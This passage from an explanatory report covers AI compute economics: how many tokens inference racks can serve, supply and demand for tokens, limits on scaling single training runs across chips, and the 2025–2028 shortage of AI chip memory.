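The totals are equal at about 870 users, as these examples show.

| Users | Moving data (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Rack output (tokens per second) | Each user's speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 150 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 435 | 1,087 | 653 | 400,000 | 920 |
| 870 | 1,304 | 1,305 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 1,739 | 2,610 | 667,000 | 380 |

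The rack is memory-bound up to 870 users, with each new user raising its output, but beyond that it is compute-bound and new users only slow everyone down. With 25,000-token prompts, it becomes compute-bound at about 130 users, because the amount of arithmetic in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. In this model, the rack becomes compute-bound because it has to process prompts, since decoding alone would remain memory-bound at any batch size.

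Speculative decoding speeds up the decode stage. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a short prompt. The large model accepts the tokens that match its own predictions, and each accepted token saves it a pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The technique does not help once the chips are compute-bound, because it uses spare arithmetic capacity.

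These estimates assume perfect hardware. To correct for that, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 public SemiAnalysis benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. In the best fit, arithmetic ran at 65% of its rated speed and memory at 30%, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. With these corrections, the rack's estimated output is about 400,000 tokens per second.

The correction also affects the crossover points of 870 and 130 users, which come from the idealised version. Memory falls further short of its rated speed than arithmetic does, so a real rack should stay memory-bound beyond those numbers of users, although speculative decoding lowers the crossover points. The figure of 400,000 is also uncertain, because the uncorrected model overestimated the test results fivefold on average and the highest-output tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

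### The price of a fast answer

The fixed delay matters most to users who want speed. At 5 milliseconds per step, no user can receive more than 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding, however few others share the rack. Commercial services run much slower. Epoch AI found speeds of about 30 to 60 tokens per second in spot checks of leading models in spring 2026.

An operator can offer faster answers by using smaller batches, but its chips then produce fewer tokens overall. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, described services that stream tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, and Pope attributed the difference mainly to batch size. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* measures the same trade-off on recorded agent sessions.

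| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | B200: tokens per second per chip | B200: cost per million tokens | GB300 rack: tokens per second per chip | GB300 rack: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4,015 | $0.12 | 19,064 | $0.034 |
| 110 | 2,363 | $0.20 | 11,604 | $0.055 |
| 148 | 1,687 | $0.28 | 10,183 | $0.063 |

These counts probably include prompt tokens, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's output figures. On the B200, doubling the speed for each user cuts the chip's output by more than half.

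A GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as a B200 and can do about 1.7 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, yet it processes about five or six times as many tokens. The likely reason is that GB300s work in larger groups. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Eight B200s, the usual number in a server, have 1.44 terabytes of memory in total, so the parameters would leave almost no room for caches. In a rack of 72 GB300s, the parameters take up about 7% of the memory.

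### How many tokens the world can produce

Epoch AI multiplied its corrected rack figures by the number of racks sold by the end of 2025: 27,000 with GB200 chips and 21,000 with the newer GB300. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens per second, they could produce the following:

| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second, with prompts |
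|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The estimate leaves out other chips, which provide about 60% of the world's AI computing power. It also assumes that the counted chips only serve users, although developers need many of them for training and research. These errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies knows which is larger.

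The fortyfold drop in output between the first row and the last exaggerates the burden of long conversations. Most of the drop comes from the longer prompts, as the last column shows. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, so in its model the rack processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch. An agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids most of that work, so the world could probably serve more such agents than the estimated 500 million.

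Epoch AI expects the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. The total arithmetic speed of the chips grows at that rate and their total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year, and in the long run the slower of the two limits the growth of capacity. The 3.4-fold forecast may already be too high, because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the growth of the installed stock will slow towards the same rate. Bandwidth also depends on HBM, which is in short supply.

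### Whether demand is growing faster

Demand is much harder to measure. Google reported that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, a figure that probably includes prompts. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing roughly tenfold a year.

Even so, the totals alone do not suggest a shortage is imminent. If all 5 billion tokens belonged to requests with 8,000-token prompts, about 560 million of them would be output, and the Blackwell racks could produce 36 times as many. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would take more than three years to catch up with supply.

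Epoch AI bases its case for an earlier crunch on how many tokens programmers could use. Some Apple engineers reportedly have an allowance of $300 a day for tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day if prompts were 25 times as long as answers. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all the daily users matched Meta's average or used the full Apple allowance, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times the estimated capacity for very long prompts.

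This is weak evidence. An allowance only caps spending, and few engineers may reach the cap. Meta and Apple are also among the richest employers in the industry, so their habits are a poor guide to what the average programmer would buy at current prices. The tenfold growth is also a poor guide to demand for large models. The figure counts tokens from models of every size, including the small ones that can write search summaries, and it covers a period in which the price of a given capability fell steeply.

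It is still plausible that demand will outrun supply. Coding agents use long contexts, their use is spreading, and Anthropic has already cut users' quotas at peak hours. If demand does outrun supply, Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller models that keep getting better.

### Measuring chips by the agents they can serve

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor measure of inference capacity if memory is the usual limit. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, published for Epoch AI in November 2026, Li proposed the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the total capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit arithmetic (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

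The Russian technology site iXBT explains the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The combined power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The index therefore puts far more weight on memory than the May model, in which the rack had to process every prompt in full.

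The comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they provided half of the world's peak arithmetic but 73% of its capacity for agents. On the index, one GB300 equals eight H200s. It has about twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth of an H200, so much of the advantage must come from the links between chips and from 4-bit arithmetic.

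Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold for the increase, but this covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies received. The index itself may be off by more. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The same shortfall across all chips would not change the growth rate, but the increase would be smaller if only the newest chips fell short, perhaps because their software is less mature. The B300 and GB300 make up 47% of the total, and halving their contribution alone would reduce the increase to about 3.5-fold, still well above the growth in peak arithmetic.

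Epoch AI also expects the pace to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The jump from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large, and the next one, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, is about 2.2-fold per chip.

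## How far one training run can spread across chips

A training run is harder to spread across chips than the work of serving users, which separate racks can do independently, because all the chips in a run work on the same parameters and have to exchange results at every update. With the hardware and methods of 2024, a three-month run would start to leave much of its chips' capacity unused at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 500 times the computation of the largest Llama 3 run. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run could not finish in three months, however many chips it used. Both figures come from a theoretical model and could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred, largely because nobody knows how much text a very large network can usefully process between updates.

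### More chips, faster chips or more time

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips, faster chips or more time. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, and larger clusters contributed most to that growth, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The original Transformer, the 2017 network that today's language models build on, was trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on about 16,000 chips for about two months, or roughly 2,000 times as many chips for 120 times as long. Each chip was also much faster.

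There is little room to make runs longer still. They rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the time the model was ready. A simple calculation shows how a later run can overtake an earlier one. Suppose that a developer fixes the chips and the training method at the start, and that waiting a year would multiply the useful work done per day by k. A run of t years that ends on a given date then does useful work in proportion to

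t × k^(−t)

which is largest when t = 1/ln k. If the developer can buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year, in line with recent chip sales, the best length is about 13 months. If better methods also triple the value of each operation every year, k is 7.5 and the best length is six months. A 12-month run that finished on the same day would then achieve 27% less, despite its head start.

This limit comes from competition between models. A company could choose to train a model for years if it were content for the model to be outdated on release.

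### Memory for training

Training takes far more memory than inference. Each parameter commonly needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, in 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which measures how a change in the parameter would affect the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages, of past gradients and of their squares, which the usual training algorithm (Adam) uses to set the size of each adjustment

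The last two items make up the optimiser state. At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model needs 6.5 terabytes, the entire memory of 81 H100s, and the backward pass needs more memory for intermediate results. Developers therefore have to split the model and its optimiser state across chips.

### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, which is the set of tokens processed between two updates. The groups then add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter, one while the groups add up their partial sums and one when the totals come back. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy receives about 1.6 terabytes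 per update at 16 bits per number. This amount does not depend on the size of the batch, so a larger batch requires less data movement per token. The groups can also divide up the optimiser state, with each one updating a slice of the parameters and sending the new values to the rest.

Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several chips. Each chip computes part of a layer's output, and the chips have to combine their parts after every one or two multiplications. Because no other method requires such frequent communication, developers keep tensor parallelism within small groups of chips that have very fast links, such as the eight H100s in a server, which Nvidia connects with NVLink.

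Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different chips. Each chip sends the next one only its last layer's output, which is one list of numbers per token. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, an eight-way tensor split of a network with 100 blocks (pairs of matrix multiplications) sends about 200 times as many numbers as an eight-way pipeline.

The drawback is idle time. If the whole batch moved through the pipeline in one piece, only one stage would work at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces, called microbatches. With P stages, the share of time that chips spend idle is

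(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

or 18% with 8 stages and 32 microbatches. A newer schedule can remove the idle time altogether. It postpones the part of the backward pass that computes the parameters' gradients, because no other stage is waiting for those, and uses the work to fill the gaps. This takes at least 2P − 1 microbatches and about twice as much memory.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts networks. It places different experts on different chips, so each token's activations have to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results then go on to the next layer.

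Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model, was trained on 4,096 chips with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism (64 × 8 × 8). Combining methods works better than relying on one because the traffic from each method grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the size of the cluster is all those numbers multiplied together. In a simplified version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis, a developer with 16 times as many chips should double the number of data-parallel and pipeline-parallel splits and quadruple the number of tensor-parallel splits.

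### The critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both split the batch, so a larger cluster needs a larger batch to keep its chips busy. The Llama Team attributed its lower utilisation on 16,384 chips to the smaller share of the batch that each group of chips received.

Batches cannot grow indefinitely without waste. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, and more tokens make it more accurate. While the estimate is poor, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates, or steps, that the run needs. Once it is accurate, doubling the batch again mostly confirms what the algorithm already has. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a formula for this in 2018:

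S(B) = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

Here S is the number of steps to reach a given loss with a batch of B tokens, and S_min is the number with an unlimited batch. Multiplying by B gives the amount of training data:

D(B) = S_min (B + B_crit) = D_min (1 + B/B_crit)

where D_min = S_min × B_crit is the least data that can reach the loss. B_crit is the critical batch size. A run at that size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

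| Batch size relative to B_crit | Steps relative to the minimum | Data and compute relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from 0.2 to 1 times B_crit cuts the number of steps by two-thirds but uses 67% more compute. Raising it from 1 to 5 times B_crit cuts the steps by only another 40% and triples the compute.

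How large is B_crit for a modern run? Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained networks of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with many batch sizes. The critical batch barely changed when they enlarged the network on the same amount of text, but it grew when they trained for longer. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, quote their fit as

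B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47

with both quantities in tokens. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of the largest Llama 3, this gives about 36 million tokens per batch, or about 430,000 steps. The Llama Team raised its batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens in the course of the run, so by this estimate it could have gone more than twice as high.

The estimate needs a lot of caution because the fit came from a single model of 302 million parameters, which Zhang and colleagues trained on at most about 25 billion tokens. Llama is more than 1,000 times as large and was trained on more than 600 times as much data. Epoch AI quotes the same fit with a coefficient of 17.75, which would give 28 million tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the fit for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, and even at that smaller scale kept batches at least 20% below the value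 it predicted.

Zhang and colleagues also define "critical" differently. Their threshold is the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict, while the formula above uses the batch size at which the data needed doubles. If the formula holds, 36 million tokens corresponds to the table's second row, and the batch that doubles the data could be as large as 180 million tokens.

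The main reason to trust the growth rate is that Bergsma and colleagues found an exponent of 0.462, close to 0.47, using a different network design, dataset and training schedule. They too found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and not on model size.

The formula implies that the smallest possible batch uses data most efficiently, but developers don't see this in practice. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaced the formula with a scaling law that has separate terms for steps and batch size. In his fit, the batch size that gives the lowest loss grows as D^0.57, or about 20 million tokens for a run of Llama's length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the formula fails for schedules that hold the learning rate constant for most of the run, which many developers now use. Beyond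 a certain point in such runs, larger batches needed less data than smaller ones. Their test networks had at most 1 billion parameters, but both results suggest that large batches are less wasteful late in training than the old formula implies.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these costs in a model of the largest possible training run. They assumed that

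- the run lasts three months and uses 20 tokens per parameter
- the chips are H100s in servers of eight, with slower InfiniBand links between servers
- the batch is 4.2 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grows with the sixth root of training compute
- the number of layers grows slowly, roughly as N^0.27
- chips never fail, and every expert receives the same number of tokens

For each size of run, their program tried every combination of parallelism methods and looked for the smallest cluster that could finish in time.

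Larger runs become difficult because these quantities grow at different rates. Suppose training compute rises a hundredfold. Parameters and tokens each rise tenfold, but the batch only about doubles, so the run must complete 4.6 times as many steps in the same three months. Each step involves about 22 times as much arithmetic spread over 100 times as many chips, so each chip does about a fifth as much work per step, divided among nearly twice as many layers.

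Small pieces of work have low arithmetic intensity, meaning they do few operations per number moved. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only 3d² numbers, so halving d halves the intensity. When d is small enough, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

In the model, utilisation for dense networks on H100s drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts networks, the limit is about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older, slower A100 has a higher limit for dense networks, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia has since increased the speed of arithmetic more than the speed of the links between chips.

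The limit is still far beyond the training run of the largest Llama 3 model. At 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy 6.4 million H100s for three months. It would cost about $49 billion at the rental price of $3.50 an hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite for September 2024. Beyond that, more chips would still shorten the run, but with diminishing returns. In a typical case, eight times as many chips would do only about four times as much work.

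Epoch AI expected runs to reach this scale in around three years, but its own figures imply closer to four. The largest known run was then about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at growth of four- to fivefold a year, a 400-fold increase takes about four years.

### The latency wall

Extra hardware can compensate for low utilisation but not for delay. However many chips share the work, each layer has to wait for the one before it, and each training step has to wait for the previous update. Every matrix multiplication also takes some minimum time to start, finish and pass on its result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate this at about 9 microseconds, based partly on a minimum of 4.5 microseconds that they measured on an A100.

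A training run with 20 tokens per parameter takes 20N/B steps. In each step, every block performs two multiplications in the forward pass, and the backward pass has to go through the same two multiplications in reverse. With L blocks and a delay of t_latency each time, the shortest possible run lasts

t_train = (20N/B) × 4L × t_latency

Solving for N gives the largest network that can finish in time:

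N = t_train × B / (80 × L × t_latency)

With three months, a batch of 4 million tokens and 120 blocks, N is about 400 trillion parameters, which puts the latency wall at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would have nearly 2 billion steps of about 4 milliseconds each, and latency would fill each step, leaving no time for arithmetic. Llama's steps took around six seconds at its largest batch size, so latency took up less than a thousandth of the time.

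Training compute grows with the square of N, so the limit on compute changes with the square of each factor in the formula. Doubling the batch size or the length of the run raises the limit fourfold, as does halving the depth of the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect growth in batch size and depth to roughly cancel out, so the limit should stay about the same even if the assumed batch of 4 million tokens is too small for such a run.

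### How well the assumptions hold up

The model's result depends most on batch size. It assumes a batch of about 9 million tokens for a run the size of Llama's, but the Llama Team used up to 16 million. When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' faster batch-size growth into the model, the point at which utilisation falls moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A still steeper trend from DeepSeek would move it to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

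Other measurements suggest a lower limit. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took copies saved at different points in the training of two networks, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training each copy with several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss after 2 billion tokens. This critical batch was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both networks. The 2024 model assumes about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the critical batch stops growing at 17 million, utilisation would start to fall at roughly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead. However, far longer runs could show further growth, and Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether their curve fits the steady growth that others found.

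Merrill and colleagues also used their results to speed up training. They started the 1-billion-parameter model on batches of about 4 million tokens and doubled the batch size twice during training. This batch size warmup took 43% fewer steps than keeping the small batch throughout, and the final loss was slightly lower (2.543 against 2.549). Using the largest batch from the start took 75% fewer steps but ended with a slightly higher loss, 2.551.

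Adding this saving to the limits above would be a mistake. The saving is relative to a run whose batch was well below the critical size for most of training, whereas the 2024 model already assumes a batch at the critical size. Developers of large models, including the Llama Team, were also raising the batch size during training before 2025. Batch size warmup is a safe way to reach the critical size, but it does not increase that size.

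The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter is also out of date, because many developers now train smaller networks on far more text. According to Bergsma and colleagues, this can speed up training, since more data allows larger batches. In one comparison with large batches, a network with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter took less time and compute to train than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. But the time saving assumes that a network half as large takes half as long per step. Near the latency wall, a step takes almost the same time however wide the network is, so training time depends almost entirely on the number of steps and layers. More data means more steps, so a large network trained on less data would finish sooner in that case.

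In Nvidia's newer racks, 72 chips share fast links, compared with eight in an H100 server. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated more extreme improvements to the H100's connections, but not the newer racks themselves. The table shows the training compute at which utilisation starts to fall in each case they simulated.

| Hardware | Dense networks (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts networks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
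| H100 servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Giving every chip in the cluster NVLink speed raises the limit by a factor of 10 to 20, so racks that connect only 72 chips this way should raise it less. The chips in these racks also do arithmetic more than twice as fast as an H100, which offsets part of the gain. The largest improvement also requires shorter delays, and delay has improved more slowly than any other important measure of hardware since 2017.

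The figures for mixture-of-experts networks are the least certain. They are based on the assumptions that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts, for which there was little evidence, and that each token goes to one expert. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight, which increases traffic between chips.

### Hardware failures

The 2024 model leaves out chip failures, which happen often in real clusters. During 54 days of the largest Llama 3 run, the Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. It traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run used 16,384 chips and had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, which is roughly one for every six years of a single chip's running time.

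Despite this, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Developers regularly save the state of the run, so after a failure they can replace the faulty server and continue from the last saved copy. The figures imply that each interruption set training back by at most about 17 minutes.

With ten times as many chips and the same failure rate and recovery time, an interruption would come every 19 minutes, and the run could lose nearly half its time. With 6.4 million chips, an interruption would come about every 28 seconds, so the run would have to continue while engineers replaced the broken parts. Data parallelism makes this possible in principle, because each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and the others can continue when one fails.

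Epoch AI considers failures an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call them "nontrivial but likely manageable" at a million chips or more. That seems reasonable for the maximum size of a run. Failures still lower utilisation in runs below that size, so estimates that ignore them are somewhat too optimistic.

### Training across several sites

One site may not have enough electricity for the largest clusters, so developers also spread runs over several data centres. Data parallelism suits this best because the sites only need to exchange gradients once per step. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way, using data parallelism between large groups of chips in different data centres and the other methods within each group.

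Based on Llama's figures, two sites would each need to send the other 810 gigabytes of gradients per step. This would require a connection of about 1.1 terabits per second if the exchange were spread over a six-second step, and ten times that if it had to finish in a tenth of the step. Optical fibre can carry this much data, but it is expensive. Distance matters little, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre.

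Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. At 100 megabits per second, one exchange would take 18 hours. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. The copies diverge during those steps, so the result is not exactly the same as ordinary training. Each site also still needs enough chips to hold a whole copy.

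In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. It shows that training over the internet works at a modest scale, but not that it could produce a leading model.

Using several sites helps a developer find enough power and space for its chips, but it does little to raise the limits on a single run. Each site needs a share of the batch, so if the batch cannot grow, adding a second site of the same size halves each chip's work.

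## The supply of AI chips and their memory

Training runs are still well below the size at which communication between chips would limit them, so for now the number of chips a developer can get matters more. In late 2026, memory was probably the scarcest part of an AI chip, and memory makers expected the shortage to last until at least 2028. Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

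### From wafer to server

An AI chip such as the H100 is a package that contains a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides production into design, fabrication and packaging, after which the finished chips go into servers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

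Fabrication depends on lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising by less than 10% a year to about 100 by 2030.

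Slow growth in the number of EUV machines does not yet limit AI chips, because most of the machines serve other products. The notes give a secondhand estimate that a gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines. The 700 or so machines that will exist by 2030 could therefore in theory support 200 gigawatts, though makers of phone, computer and memory chips will go on using many of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold by late 2025 needed a little over 10 gigawatts. Patel expects EUV to become the bottleneck between 2028 and 2030.

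TSMC makes the processors for AI chips on its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre production lines. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of this capacity in 2025. The lines were busy, but an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid TSMC's other customers instead of waiting for a new factory.

That option will not last long. If TSMC added no capacity and AI companies doubled their use of wafers every year, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. TSMC is adding capacity, so they should reach that share later. Still, Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometre lines. According to the interview notes, Nvidia has already secured more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027.

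Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, mounts both on a shared piece of silicon with very fine wiring. The same four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and over 90% of HBM by value, so AI companies have almost no other buyers left to outbid.

Packaging has been a bottleneck before. In 2023 SemiAnalysis expected the H100 to remain sold out into early 2024 and attributed the shortage to packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 151,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023 and about 649,000 H100s and H200s in the same quarter a year later, so suppliers can relieve this kind of shortage fairly quickly. TSMC has kept expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity since. Live in the Future, a small website and not a strong source, puts that capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a target of 130,000 for late 2026.

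Assembly into servers is the fastest stage. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

The four designers spent $52 billion on wafers, packaging and HBM in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. This 2.4-fold increase roughly matches the increase in the computing power they sold, so growth in 2025 came almost entirely from spending more on parts rather than from getting more computing power per dollar of parts.

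### Why memory ran short

The chips stacked in HBM are a type of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They also make ordinary DRAM in the same factories, starting from the same kind of wafer. AI companies already buy almost all HBM, so additional supply has to come from new factories or from production lines that would otherwise make ordinary memory.

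Switching production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM reduces the total supply of memory, because HBM needs more wafer area for the same capacity. Suppose a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. A company that moves 10% of its wafers from DRAM to HBM then loses 10% of its former output and gains HBM equal to only 3.3% of that output.

The next generations of memory will probably make the shortage worse. In October 2026, Samsung's head of memory sales, Jaejoong Kim, said that the coming HBM4E and HBM5 standards need larger dies with more metal layers. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) ("The total memory shortage will last at least two years") reports that Samsung has increased its investment but does not expect to produce more. Kim called this a physical limit on supply. Enough new factories would remove this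 limit, unlike the latency wall in training.

The memory shortage began in 2025 as AI data centres bought more memory of every kind. The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* describes how manufacturers moved wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which left less memory for servers, computers and phones and raised prices across the market.

Company accounts give an idea of how far prices rose:

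| Company | Latest quarter reported by October 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | revenue of 195.3 trillion won | revenue 2.3-fold, operating profit 8.8-fold |
| SK Hynix | revenue of $78.3 billion | revenue 4.3-fold, operating profit 7.3-fold |
| Micron | revenue of $54.2 billion | revenue 4.8-fold |

No memory company can quadruple its output in a year, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. Samsung's results also suggest this, because at least four-fifths of its additional revenue was profit. That would be very unlikely if the revenue had come from making more chips, which cost money to produce. Samsung also sells phones and other products, so its figures understate the change in its memory business.

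This has affected buyers of consumer electronics most. Samsung's analysts expect worldwide phone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. AI companies also pay more, because their servers need ordinary memory and solid-state drives as well as HBM. According to the notes on Patel's interview, memory now accounts for 30% of the capital spending of the largest technology companies.

### When producers expect relief

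The three manufacturers broadly agree that the shortage will be worse in 2027 than in 2026, but differ on how long it will last. Samsung, which has already allocated all the HBM4 it will make in 2027, expects supply to remain short in 2028. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply in the company's fiscal years 2027 and 2028 to be "much tighter" than in 2026.

SK Hynix is the most pessimistic about supply. In July its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the memory shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company still expected the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). One reason is that factories are slow to build. A new $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí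 může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* ["The memory shortage may last until 2030, says manufacturer SK Hynix"]).

Memory companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts need independent support. Long-term contracts provide part of it. Samsung has signed agreements with ten large customers that cover 60–70% of its capacity, and Micron has 26 agreements, some of which run through 2031. Reports about SK Hynix conflict. Root.cz says more than half of the company's planned 2027 and 2028 capacity is under contract, while CNews says its production is practically sold out until 2029.

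Contracts show that buyers expect a shortage too, but buyers can be wrong, and some may over-order to make sure they get enough. SK Hynix's claim that HBM demand is about twice the supply is therefore hard to take literally. Micron's customers have pledged $32 billion, which is only about 60% of its revenue from a single quarter.

Memory shortages have a history of ending in gluts, and some observers expect this one to do the same. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, July 2026) describes investors' worries that record spending on AI data centres could end in oversupply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. A glut by 2028 would require either much weaker demand for AI or faster expansion than manufacturers now plan. Much weaker demand is possible, but it would be odd for a forecast of AI's growth to rely on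 it. A shortage through 2027 seems likely, but the balance of supply and demand after 2028 is much less certain.

Memory was probably the tightest stage of AI chip production in late 2026. Samsung's HBM4 was sold out more than a year ahead, while packaging capacity was on course to double in under two years and AI companies could still take wafers from other buyers. But a company with plenty of memory still cannot ship a chip without packaging, as eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* points out about processors. Easing one shortage may therefore expose another.

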